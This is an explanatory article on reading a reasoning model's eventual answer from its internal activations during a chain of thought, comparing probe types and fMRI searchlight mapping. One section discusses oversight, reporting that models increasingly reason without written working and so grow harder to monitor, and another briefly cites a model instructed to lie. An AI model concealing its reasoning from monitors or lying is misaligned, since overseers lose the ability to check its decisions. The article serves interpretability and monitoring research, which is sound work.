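# Locating where in a reasoning trace a language model's belief forms, from its activations

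## What would it mean to find where a belief forms in a reasoning trace?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run to thousands of words on a hard question. Several research groups have trained small programs to predict the final answer from the numbers inside such models while the trace is still being written, sometimes long before the answer is apparent from the text. Whether these predictions show that the model decided on its answer at a particular word depends on how such models pass information along a text, and on what "decided" means.

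### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token's place in the sequence is its token position. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. The list at one position after one layer is an activation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) uses Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with 32 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation. A trace of 1,000 tokens in that model produces 32,000 activations, or about 82 million numbers. A decoder is any procedure that predicts something, such as the final answer, from some of these activations. A probe is a small decoder, often a weighted sum, trained on activations with known labels.

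At each layer, the model uses attention to update the activation at each position with information from the activations at other positions. In these models, information flows only forward, so position 8 can draw on the question and positions 1 to 7 but not on position 9. An activation therefore stays the same however the text continues. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They let a model finish its trace, ran the whole text through the model in one pass, and extracted the activations at the positions they wanted.

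The model generates each token from the last-layer activation at the previous position, so whatever produces a word is present at least one position before the word appears.

Suppose a model has to work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 85 minutes. The options are A) 15:35, B) 16:05, C) 16:15 and D) 16:25. The model writes the following trace, in which each word, time or punctuation mark counts as one token for simplicity.

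> (1) Maybe (2) B (3) ? (4) An (5) hour (6) later (7) is (8) 15:50 (9) , (10) and (11) 25 (12) more (13) minutes (14) gives (15) 16:15 (16) . (17) So (18) C

A claim about position identifies one of these tokens as the place where C became the model's answer. It might be token 8, where the first half of the sum is done, or token 14, because the activation there has to produce the time that appears at token 15. Or the model might have reached C while reading the question, in which case it was never considering B when it wrote "Maybe B?". Published claims also pick out a position. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) plots a probe's accuracy along individual traces, draws a dashed line where the accuracy first spikes, and prints the reasoning on either side of the line. Readers of such a plot will find it hard not to search the nearby words for whatever settled the answer.

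### Four claims about one position

"The belief in C forms at token 14" can mean any of these:

1. **Readable at 14.** A decoder that sees only the activation at token 14 can predict C.
2. **Readable by 14.** A decoder that sees all the activations up to token 14 can predict C.
3. **Computed at 14.** The model worked out C at that position and did not copy it from an earlier one.
4. **Used from 14.** The model's later output depends on its state at token 14, so a change to that state could change the answer.

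The gap between "readable at" and "readable by" is large. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of decoder on DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, as it answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a test of general and academic knowledge. A linear probe that saw one token at a time predicted the model's final answer 31.85% of the time, averaged over positions, compared with about 25% for blind guessing. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, reached 87.98%. So at a typical point in a trace, the answer was readable from the tokens so far, but the score alone doesn't show which tokens made it readable. Esakkiraja and colleagues instead trained a separate probe for every pairing of layer and position they sampled, so each score applies to a single layer and position.

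Even a score tied to one place doesn't show that the model computed the answer there. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) calls this problem "decoding from the retina", a phrase from neuroscience. The light falling on the retina contains everything needed to identify an object, so a powerful enough decoder could name the object from retinal activity, although the retina does not recognise objects. The question in a reasoning trace is like the light on the retina. The numbers 14:50 and 85 fix the arrival time, so a powerful enough decoder could do the addition itself from the question's activations and report C before token 1, even if the model had not yet done so.

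Keeping the decoder simple guards against it doing the sum itself, but not against copying. Once the model has the arrival time at token 14, attention can carry it to tokens 15, 16 and 17, and a probe may then read C at all of them. Because attention runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, if a decoder too simple to do the sum reliably reads C at token 14, the model had the information needed for C by that token. A failure to read C at token 8 doesn't show that the information arrived later, because the decoder may have been tuned to the wrong pattern.

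The position an answer is "used from" can also differ from the position where the model first computes it. A model could compute C at token 14, never use that state, and work out the letter again at token 17 from the time it has just written. A state can also matter a great deal without being where the answer forms. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of removing part-of-speech information from an early layer, which hurts the model's performance even if the model processes parts of speech several layers later. Similarly, deleting the "25" at token 11 of a trace might well ruin the answer, but that would not show that the model does its adding at token 11.

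To test whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to intervene by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes. Some interventions aren't tied to a single position in the trace. Esakkiraja and colleagues looked at activations from just before the trace and found a direction that separates cases where the model goes on to call an external tool from cases where it doesn't. Adding or subtracting that direction flipped many of the decisions. But they applied it while the model processed the prompt and throughout its generated output, so the experiment is good evidence that the direction affects the decision but much weaker evidence about any single position.

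### What stands in for belief

It is unclear whether language models have beliefs at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that an internal state can carry information about the world without being a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets criteria that an internal representation should meet before it is useful to call it a belief, and allows that language models may contain nothing that meets them. Decoding studies mostly use a weaker notion of belief, an internal state that favours one final answer. They still need an observable proxy for that state, and their choice of proxy varies.

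The most common choice of label is the model's own final answer. Boppana and colleagues label every trace with the option the model ended on and train the probe to predict that label from earlier activations. In the train example, the label is C at every token, including token 2, where the model may have leaned towards B. A probe trained this way can still pick up a change of mind. On one question about Python, the probe predicted option B until step 38, where the model compared Python 3 with Python 2, and then the prediction changed. But when such a probe does badly early in a trace, its accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model favours another option or none.

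Other studies score against the correct answer rather than the model's own answer. The two are the same when the model is right, as in all the traces Han and colleagues analyse, but they differ when it is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes could recover the correct answer while the model was generating a wrong one. It is unclear whether that correct answer counts as the model's belief, since it did not determine the output. The choice of target also affects what counts as settling. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats a model as committed once the answer elicited from it is correct at one cut-off point in the trace and at every later one, so a model that settles early and firmly on a wrong answer never counts as committed.

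In forced answering, which needs no decoder, the researcher cuts the trace short, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) do this after every sentence and compare each forced answer with the one the model gives after its full trace, deliberately ignoring correctness. They place the "commitment boundary" at the sentence with the largest single rise in the model's confidence, so the method locates it to the nearest sentence rather than the nearest token.

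Forced answering measures the answer a model would give if stopped, which can differ from the belief it held when left uninterrupted. The added phrase gives the model a few more positions in which to compute. On an easy question, it may work out C only after the cut, so the forced answer would be weak evidence of its state before then. Boppana and colleagues compared probes with forced answers and found that they sometimes disagreed. Early in DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, the forced answer matched the model's eventual choice more often than the probe did. On the same questions, the probe matched more often for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

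Where a belief seems to form also depends on which traces a study keeps. Scalena and colleagues drop those where the model could already answer correctly without a trace, because they want cases in which the reasoning helped. In the remaining traces, the model commits to an answer around the middle, on average. Boppana and colleagues keep the easy cases, and on MMLU-Redux they can often read the answer from the very start of the trace. The two results therefore don't estimate the same quantity.

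### The comparison with brain imaging

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty earlier. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into voxels, small boxes of tissue typically two or three millimetres on a side, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. The scanner detects neurons firing only indirectly, through a change in blood oxygen that peaks about five seconds later and takes longer still to fade, so the signal is blurred in space and time. For years researchers mostly tested voxels one at a time. From the early 2000s many trained classifiers on the pattern across many voxels to tell, for instance, which kind of picture a person was looking at. Ivanova and colleagues trace the probing of artificial networks back to this method, called multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA).

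MVPA is good at showing that a set of voxels contains some information. Neuroscientists also wanted maps, so they had to decide which tissue to attribute a decoder's success to when it used many voxels. One popular method, the searchlight, decodes from a small sphere of voxels and assigns the score to its centre. Researchers have debated what such maps show for about two decades and have worked out in some detail how they go wrong.

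The parallel with brain imaging is limited because a researcher with access to a language model can record every activation exactly, rather than inferring activity from blood flow, and can rerun the same trace with a single number changed. Ivanova and colleagues note that causal manipulations of brains are typically less precise. But researchers can make the same inference in both cases, from "this group of measurements predicts the answer" to "the answer is here". The disputes over brain maps show several ways that inference can fail, each of which still has to be checked against how language models work.

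### Why position matters for oversight

Much of the interest in reading activations comes from people who want to supervise AI systems. Usually, one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, finds that many of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

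One of those properties is that hard problems force a model to write down its working. According to the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers also expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text, and mention activations as another place to look.

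How much a supervisor needs to know about a belief's position in the trace depends on the job. For an alarm that halts an agent, "readable by" is enough, because the alarm has to fire before the harmful action but it doesn't matter which token triggers it. "Readable by" is also enough for cutting traces short to save money. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, which cut token use by 68% on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original performance, and they didn't need to locate where the answer had formed. An investigation after an agent has done damage requires more, because investigators will want to know which sentence of its reasoning, or which document it had just read, turned it towards that action. They need evidence about where the model computed its decision and which states it went on to use, and a decoder that pools the whole trace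 could be right every time without providing that evidence.

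## How do decoders read an answer from a trace, and from how many tokens?

Decoding studies use several methods to read an answer from a partly written trace. Each method scores every answer option using the trace up to some position t. The methods draw on very different amounts of the model's activity, so a score "at t" doesn't always mean the same thing.

| Method | How it scores the options | What it uses | Position that gets the score |
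|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A learned weighted sum | One activation, at t | t |
| Logit lens | The model's own output step, applied early | One activation, at t | t |
| Mean reader | A weighted sum of an average | One layer, tokens 1 to t | t |
| Window reader | A weighted sum of a short average | One layer, the last m tokens up to t | Usually t |
| Attention probe | An average with learned weights | One layer, tokens 1 to t | t |
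| Forced answering | The model's own answer after a cut | All layers, tokens 1 to t, plus an added phrase | t, where the cut falls |

The last column shows that all six methods assign their score to t, although four compute it from more than the activation at t.

### Reading one activation

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For answer option k and the activation xₜ at position t, the score is

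> scoreₖ(t) = wₖ · xₜ + bₖ

Here wₖ is a list of weights as long as the activation, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and sum", and bₖ is a constant. Four options need four lists of weights. A function called softmax then turns the four scores into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

> pₖ = exp(scoreₖ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

The formula doesn't specify whether the probe uses the same weights at every position. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained separate weights for each position they sampled. That works when a position plays the same role in every trace, as the last token of the question does. But token 400, for example, has no consistent role across traces, so a probe for the middle of long traces usually has to use the same weights at every position.

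The logit lens needs no training. A language model finishes its work on each token by converting the last-layer activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an activation from an earlier layer:

> vocabulary scores = U · norm(xₜ)

where U is the model's own output matrix and norm is the rescaling that normally comes before it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applied the lens at every layer and position of a model with instructions to lie. At formatting tokens that come before the reply, the middle and late layers favoured possible lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Only at the final layer did the model switch to the formatting token that actually came next. So the lens can pick up a candidate answer at a position where the text gives no hint of one. It can only pick up what the output matrix can translate, though. A model might favour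 option C in some form that the matrix doesn't turn into the letter "C", so finding nothing with the lens is weak evidence that nothing is there.

### Combining many activations

The simplest pooled reader averages all the activations so far and applies a linear probe to the average:

> scoreₖ(t) = wₖ · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ)/t + bₖ

Because the probe is linear, averaging the activations and then scoring the result gives the same answer as scoring each activation and then averaging the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores first, which also allows a heat map with one score per token. But if training only rewards a correct average, the scores of individual tokens can still be wrong.

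A window reader averages only the last m activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) slides such a window along a text and uses the highest score as the score for the whole text, which suits an alarm that only has to flag the text. A study of where a belief forms also has to assign each window's score to one of its tokens. Choosing the last token or the middle one is a convention, since the choice doesn't change the decoder's output.

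Some pooled readers produce a vector that doesn't correspond to any single token. For example, one option in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) takes the largest value of each activation entry across all the tokens, so the first entry might come from token 3 and the second from token 90.

The attention probe has one list of weights, q, for measuring a token's relevance, and another list, vₖ, for each answer option:

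> aₛ = exp(q · xₛ) / Σᵣ exp(q · xᵣ)
>
> scoreₖ(t) = Σₛ aₛ (vₖ · xₛ)

Both sums run over tokens 1 to t. The relevance weights aₛ add up to 1, and vₖ · xₛ is token s's score for option k, so the final score is a weighted average of the token scores. Boppana and colleagues took this design from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which used it as a baseline for testing a different kind of probe.

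In the train example from the previous section, the model writes "16:15" at token 15 and a full stop at token 16. Suppose that q · x is 4 for token 15 and 0 for each of the others. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, token 15 has a relevance weight of 54.6/(54.6 + 15), or 78%, when the probe runs at token 16. Each of the other fifteen tokens gets about 1.4%. A plain average would give every token 6.25%. If the activation at token 15 adds strongly to the score for C, the probe will output C, and the researcher will record that result at token 16.

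When q is all zeros, every token gets the same weight, so the attention probe reads their mean. *ReLope* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether a model will answer questions about images correctly. It starts with q near zero and lets training move the weights away from a plain average. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, adds a learned preference for earlier or later positions. In the limit, a preference for later positions puts all the weight on the last token, which makes the probe equivalent to a linear probe on that token.

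Researchers can also update an attention probe cheaply as the model writes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that there is no need to recompute the whole softmax for each new token. Both the top and the bottom of the fraction are running totals, so

> scoreₖ(t) = (1 − aₜ) × scoreₖ(t − 1) + aₜ (vₖ · xₜ)

where aₜ is the new token's share of the weight. If aₜ is small, nearly all of the score "at t" is left over from earlier tokens.

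In forced answering, the model itself pools information across the trace. Boppana and colleagues cut the trace and added text that closes the reasoning and opens an answer field, so that the next token should be a letter. They then applied a softmax to the model's scores for the four letters. The model can attend to every earlier token at every layer when it produces those scores, whereas a linear probe reads one layer at one token. Researchers can cut the trace at any token but often choose natural breaks. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who have built a set of tasks for testing ways to analyse reasoning traces, insert "So, the answer is:" at each sentence boundary.

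### The comparison on DeepSeek-R1

Boppana and colleagues tested linear and attention probes on DeepSeek-R1, using 5,280 MMLU-Redux questions after removing faulty ones. They collected activations from every layer at every token and trained one attention probe per layer, cutting the training traces at random points so that each probe would learn to handle a prefix of any length. Then they ran the probes at every position on 528 questions the probes hadn't seen. They averaged accuracy over all positions within each question, then over questions, and reported the best layer.

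The attention probe's 87.98% and the linear probe's 31.85% are averages of this kind. An attention probe they trained on random labels scored 28.24%, and elsewhere in the paper they put chance at about 28% rather than 25%. By that standard, the linear probe scored less than four percentage points above chance.

They included the random-label probe to check that an attention probe doesn't learn to answer the questions itself, but it's a weak check. No decoder can predict random labels on new questions, however much computation it can do, so this probe would have scored at chance in any case. The probe trained on MMLU-Redux also predicted 67.77% of the model's answers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without further training. This is more reassuring, because it shows that the probe hadn't just learned the subject matter of one test.

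Boppana and colleagues infer from the linear probe's failure that the model doesn't keep its final answer in the activation at every token. They write that "the belief state updates dynamically at specific tokens", and they attribute the attention probe's success to its ability to give those tokens more weight. If they are right, those tokens are worth looking for.

An average over positions can't distinguish a strong signal at a few tokens from a faint signal at every token. Suppose the answer were perfectly readable at one token in twenty and unreadable elsewhere. The linear probe would score 100% on 5% of tokens and about 28.24% on the rest, for an average of 31.8%. A faint signal at every token, worth three or four extra correct guesses in a hundred, would produce the same average. The paper's map of accuracy along the trace shows the linear probe slightly above chance in the later layers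 and towards the end of the trace. The map can't distinguish the two cases either, because it lines traces up by relative position. If the important tokens fall 30% of the way through one trace and 55% of the way through another, the map blurs them together.

### Was the linear probe badly trained?

Both probes used the same training settings, including a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.001. Boppana and colleagues chose these settings after trying nine combinations, but only on attention probes. With a learning rate a hundred times smaller, the attention probe's accuracy fell from 87.98% to about 25.5%, so anyone who had tried only that rate would have concluded that pooling fails too.

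Other results also suggest that training is delicate here. For a 14-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek-R1 family, the attention probes failed on most layers, and Boppana and colleagues suggest that unstable training may be the reason. EleutherAI's mean readers did better when trained with LBFGS instead of AdamW, another standard training algorithm. In its tests on ordinary text classification, the choice of reader also mattered far less than it did on DeepSeek-R1. Mean readers beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets and lost to them on another, and attention probes were mostly comparable to whichever was better. A gap of 56 points is therefore a reason to check that the weaker probe was trained well.

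Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes more fairly by searching over 50 settings for each kind. When predicting whether a model was about to stop reasoning, all their probes, including the linear one, had an AUC above 0.90 on problems unlike those in their training data. (AUC is the probability that a decoder ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) This doesn't show that linear probes can read answers well from DeepSeek-R1, because the target was the end of the reasoning rather than the answer, and the search for the linear probe included different ways of combining tokens. But Boppana and colleagues' comparison would be much more convincing if they had run a similar search for each kind of probe.

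Tuning is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because a linear probe with its own tuning has also struggled. In a small experiment on Gemma-3 27B, an open model from Google, a researcher took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and reduced the options for each to the correct one and a random wrong one. The researcher trained linear classifiers at a sample of layers, using single activations from the last 100 tokens of the trace, and tuned the penalty on large weights for each layer. The traces averaged 260 tokens. Accuracy stayed near 50%, chance for two options, until about 40 tokens from the end. It then rose slowly and reached the model's own accuracy of 86% only in the last 10 tokens. The researcher concluded that the model mainly computes its answer at the end.

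That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. The classifiers had to predict the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a classifier that read the model's belief perfectly would have been scored as wrong on the one question in seven that the model missed. The training set of 500 questions was also small for activations of roughly 5,000 numbers each, so the classifiers could easily have missed a weak signal. The answer also became readable earlier when the prompt told the model to pick an answer first and then work out a probability.

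### One set of weights for every position

Both experiments appear to have used one set of probe weights per layer for all the positions tested. This would be a problem if the model represents its answer differently at different points. In the train example, the activation at token 14 has to produce the time 16:15, while the one at token 17 has to produce the letter C. Either activation could determine the answer, but a probe for letters might only decode it from the second.

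Linear probes do much better at a position with a fixed role. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks for linear probes that read only the last token before the trace. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. They argue that pooling activations across tokens "recovers signal that no single position retains", and a pooled probe worked best when the model was forecasting news events. But for mathematics problems, they selected a probe that reads one token, immediately before the final answer. It reached an AUC of 0.894 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 0.929 for a version with further training. Predicting whether an answer is correct is different from predicting which answer it is, but these results show that one activation can carry a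 lot of information about the outcome. The 31.85% on DeepSeek-R1 applies to arbitrary positions, so it is not a limit on what any single activation contains.

The attention probe also uses one vₖ for every position, but it works better because it can give almost no weight to tokens where vₖ doesn't fit. It needs only a few tokens that represent the answer in the right format. On this account, the model might well represent its answer at every token after settling on it, and the linear probe would still fail at most of those tokens.

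### Many weak signals

Pooling can also succeed without any especially informative tokens. Suppose there are two options and the decoder's guess from each token is right only 55% of the time. If the guesses were independent, a majority vote over 101 tokens would be right about 84% of the time, and one over 1,001 tokens more than 99.9% of the time. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the guesses are far from independent and the real gain would be smaller, but even a modest gain per token could add up over a long trace. The answer could then be read from the first 1,001 tokens together but not reliably from any one of them, so there would be no single position at which to locate it.

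Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, offer some support for this, although they weren't predicting answers. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They then took the last-layer activations from the first 128 tokens it wrote, and tested whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that look alike. If uᵢ is the vector for caption i and gᵢ is a vision model's vector for the matching image, the two tables of similarities are

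> Kᵢⱼ = uᵢ · uⱼ and Lᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ

Their measure, centred kernel alignment, adjusts both tables to remove overall averages and then computes

> alignment = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ ⟨L, L⟩)

where ⟨K, L⟩ means "multiply matching entries and sum". A score of 1 means that the two tables agree perfectly, and unrelated tables score about 0.

The average of all 128 activations scored 0.411, while the best single position scored 0.291. An average weighted by attention scored about the same as the best position, 0.293, but its weights weren't trained for the task, as an attention probe's are. Averaging the activations from the prompt scored only 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. Pooling therefore helped only on text the model had generated. Wang and colleagues conclude that information about the scene is spread across the generated tokens, with different tokens carrying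 complementary parts.

A simpler possibility is that every token carries much the same gist of the scene, mixed with material of its own such as grammar and the choice of the next word. Averaging would cancel the token-specific material and keep the gist. Wang and colleagues tested whether averaging inflates the score artificially, and found that its advantage disappeared when they shuffled the pairing of captions and images. This shows that averaging doesn't create alignment between unrelated captions and images, but the advantage would also disappear if the tokens shared a gist and differed only in noise. They also found that averaging across separate runs of the same prompt improves alignment, which fits either account.

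Their alignment measure also penalizes single tokens more than a probe would. It counts every direction in the activation, so information about the token's own grammar lowers the score, while a trained probe can learn to ignore that information. The drop from 0.411 to 0.291 may therefore overstate how much a good single-position probe would lose.

They repeated part of the experiment on mathematics and science questions, using worked solutions in place of images. Combining the first, middle and final thirds of the generated text again gave better alignment than any one third. This is closer to a reasoning trace, but the text is only 128 tokens long. In the sample they print, the model has to count the divisors of 196, and the text ends while the model is still recalling the general method. Information about a problem may be spread across the opening of a trace before there is an answer to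 find.

### When the answer lies in the comparison

The attention formula also allows a probe to reach high accuracy when no token contributes a prediction of the final answer as such. Suppose the activation at each option in the question identifies that option, so that A's token raises the probe's score for A, B's token raises its score for B, and so on. Suppose also that the activation at the option the model favours carries a mark, and that q has learned to detect it. If the model favours C, the attention probe will output C because C's token gets the most weight. A linear probe applied to a single option's token would output that option whether or not the model favoured it, so on average it would do no better than chance. Boppana and colleagues' accuracy maps extend back into the question, so their probe can use the tokens in the list of options.

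Here the answer depends on which of several tokens has the strongest mark, so no single token clearly holds it. The same could happen within the trace, where a model often discusses each option in turn and approves of one.

A more careful experiment could separate several of these explanations by using the same traces and target throughout, tuning every probe separately, and widening a window reader from one token to the whole prefix. If the answer sits at particular tokens, accuracy should jump when the window reaches one of them, and the jumps should appear in individual traces even if averaging hides them. If the answer is spread thinly across tokens, accuracy should climb steadily with the window's length, wherever the window lies. If one set of weights can't fit every position, training a separate linear probe for each group of tokens with similar roles, such as the tokens just before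 each mention of an option, should recover much of the lost accuracy while still reading one activation at a time.

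## How do searchlight maps of the brain misplace information?

A searchlight assigns the score from a sphere of voxels to the voxel at its centre, much as a window reader assigns its score to one token. Kriegeskorte, Goebel and Bandettini introduced the method in *Information-based functional brain mapping* (2006) to find where the brain holds information about, for instance, whether a person is looking at a face or a house. Within a few years, other researchers had shown that searchlight maps can mark the wrong voxels for purely geometric reasons.

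### From a sphere of voxels to a map

Researchers who tested voxels one at a time for a difference between two conditions usually smoothed the data first, which mixes each voxel's signal with its neighbours'. Kriegeskorte (2004) argued in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging of the human object-vision system* that this discards information. If one voxel responds more to faces and the next responds more to houses by the same amount, smoothing averages the two differences to nearly zero. Testing voxels one at a time can also miss weak differences. In a simulated region of 30 voxels, no single voxel showed a significant difference, but a test on all 30 together did.

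A searchlight keeps neighbouring voxels separate and analyses them jointly. A typical version works like this:

1. Choose a radius, such as three voxels.
2. Pick a central voxel and take all the voxels within that radius of it.
3. Train a classifier on their activity in most of the trials and test it on the rest. Repeat with different trials held back, and average the accuracy. (This is cross-validation.)
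4. Write the average accuracy at the central voxel.
5. Do the same with every other voxel as the centre.
6. Make a map for each person, line up the brains, and test at each location whether accuracy across people is above chance.

The 2006 paper used a different score, the distance between the average patterns for the two conditions, adjusted for correlated noise. *Analyzing for information, not activation, to exploit high-resolution fMRI* (Kriegeskorte and Bandettini, 2007) added the test across people. The method analyses each person separately and combines only the scores, so two people's patterns can differ completely within a sphere and still count towards the same result.

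Kriegeskorte and Bandettini also give a shortcut that shows how close a searchlight is to ordinary smoothing. For each voxel u, compute t(u), the difference between conditions relative to its uncertainty. Then square these values and add them up within each sphere:

> score(v) = Σ t(u)², over all voxels u within the radius of v

This is equivalent to a searchlight that uses the plain distance between the two average patterns. If the face voxel has a t-value of 3 and the house voxel has −3, their average is 0 but their squares add to 18. Squaring therefore keeps information that smoothing would lose, but the sum still spreads each voxel's contribution over a sphere of searchlight centres.

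These spheres grow quickly with their radius, from 7 voxels at a radius of one voxel to 33 at two and 123 at three. *Searchlight Classification Informative Region Mixture Model (SCIM)* (2021), which analyses brain responses to sounds, uses a radius of three. At that size, the spheres around two adjacent voxels share 94 voxels, so neighbouring scores come mostly from the same data.

### One informative voxel can mark 123

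Viswanathan, Cieslak and Grafton (2012), in *On the geometric structure of fMRI searchlight-based information maps*, worked out how this overlap affects a map. Distance is symmetric, so with a radius of three voxels, the spheres that contain voxel A are the 123 centred on the voxels in A's own sphere. Suppose A is the only voxel in the brain that distinguishes faces from houses, and that a classifier succeeds whenever A is among its inputs. All 123 spheres then score highly, and the map marks a ball of 123 voxels, 122 of which do not distinguish the two. If voxels are three millimetres wide, 27 cubic millimetres of informative tissue appear on the map as a blob of about 3.3 cubic centimetres.

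They confirmed this in a simulated slice of brain. One voxel had an average response of +2 in one condition and −2 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1, and every other voxel contained only noise. At each searchlight radius they tried, the area with accuracy above 80% had exactly the size and shape of the searchlight. Accuracy stayed high out to the edge of that area, so it could not be used to tell which voxel inside was informative. A researcher could guess that the informative voxel was in the middle of a single area, but that stops working once several areas overlap.

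Viswanathan and colleagues also proved that, if the classifier never misses information in its sphere, a larger radius marks more voxels, unless the map is already empty or full. A researcher who sees the marked areas grow might conclude that the larger searchlight is more sensitive, although it may have found nothing new. They mention a 2009 study by Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson in which a radius of 8 millimetres, but not one of 4 millimetres, marked everything except one region of prefrontal cortex.

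Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that 430 informative voxels, evenly spaced among 147,420, would be enough to mark an entire brain. This is too low for the spheres they had in mind, because they did the calculation with cubes seven voxels wide. Such a cube contains 343 voxels, whereas a sphere with a radius of 8 millimetres contains only 81 voxels of the size they assumed. With spheres, it would take at least 1,820 informative voxels, which is still only about 1.2% of the total.

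These results all assume a classifier that detects any information in its sphere, however many uninformative voxels the sphere also contains. Viswanathan and colleagues accept that real classifiers fall short of this. With few trials, a classifier can easily miss one informative voxel among 122 uninformative ones, so a real blob may be smaller or more ragged than the theory predicts. But a better classifier would bring the blob closer to the full 123 voxels, so improving detection can make the map less precise.

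### Weak voxels can leave small marks, or marks in the wrong place

Suppose that two voxels distinguish faces from houses only when a classifier is given both. If they are adjacent, 94 spheres contain both. If they are four voxels apart in a straight line, only 23 spheres do, all centred between the two. The map then leaves both informative voxels unmarked, because a sphere centred on either one doesn't reach the other. If they are six apart, the map marks only the voxel midway between them.

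Voxels can depend on each other in this way when they share noise. Viswanathan and colleagues simulated one voxel whose average response differed slightly between conditions and another whose average response didn't differ at all. The second voxel's noise was the exact opposite of the first's, so adding the two responses cancelled the noise and left the difference. The first voxel allowed some decoding by itself, so the resulting map showed a low plateau of accuracy around it. Accuracy was much higher at the centres of spheres that contained both voxels, but there were always fewer of these centres than a single strong voxel would have produced.

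A large region of weakly informative voxels can also appear small on the map. Suppose a ball contains 123 voxels, each of which lets a classifier guess correctly 54% of the time. If their noise is independent, an ideal classifier needs 71 of them to reach 80% accuracy. The sphere centred on the ball contains all 123. Moving it one step in one direction leaves 94 informative voxels inside, and moving it one step in each of two directions leaves 80. If it moves any further, it contains at most 69, which is too few. At a threshold of 80%, the map marks only 19 voxels for this region, compared with 123 for the single strong voxel in the earlier example.

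If the researcher lowers the threshold to 60%, a searchlight needs only seven of the weak voxels to pass, and the marked area extends well beyond the ball. So the size of the marked area depends on the searchlight's radius, the threshold and the signal strength, as well as on how much tissue is informative.

### Smearing before the decoder runs

Even a decoder that reads one voxel can find information in the wrong place if earlier steps have already mixed the voxels together. Researchers do this deliberately when they smooth the data, replacing each voxel's signal with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' signals. The width of the weighting, measured where the weight falls to half its peak, sets how far the mixing reaches. In *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014) calculated that at a width of one voxel, the neighbours contribute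 twice as much to the smoothed signal as the voxel itself, and that at two voxels, or 6 millimetres in a typical scan, they contribute over 90% of it. Whole-brain studies traditionally used widths of 8 to 10 millimetres.

Smoothing can also merge two nearby areas of activity into one that peaks between them, where there was never any activity. Stelzer and colleagues found that, in a high-resolution scan, a smoothing width of only 1 millimetre created apparent activity in anatomically impossible places.

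Pattern decoding generally doesn't need smoothing, and may be better without it. *Searchlight mapping reveals brain regions whose activity patterns carry particular information*, a web page from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes simulations in which smoothing made every method, including searchlights, worse at detecting the effects. Stelzer and colleagues point out that even without smoothing, software blends neighbouring voxels when it corrects for head movement or fits a brain to a standard template.

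The blood supply also mixes signals. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini describe a 2001 experiment by Cheng and colleagues on visual cortex, where stripes of tissue 0.5 to 1 millimetre wide respond mainly to one eye or the other. Stimulating either eye activated largely the same voxels. The stripes appeared only when the researchers subtracted one eye's map from the other's. That worked because the two sets of stripes don't overlap, and most experiments can't count on such a separation.

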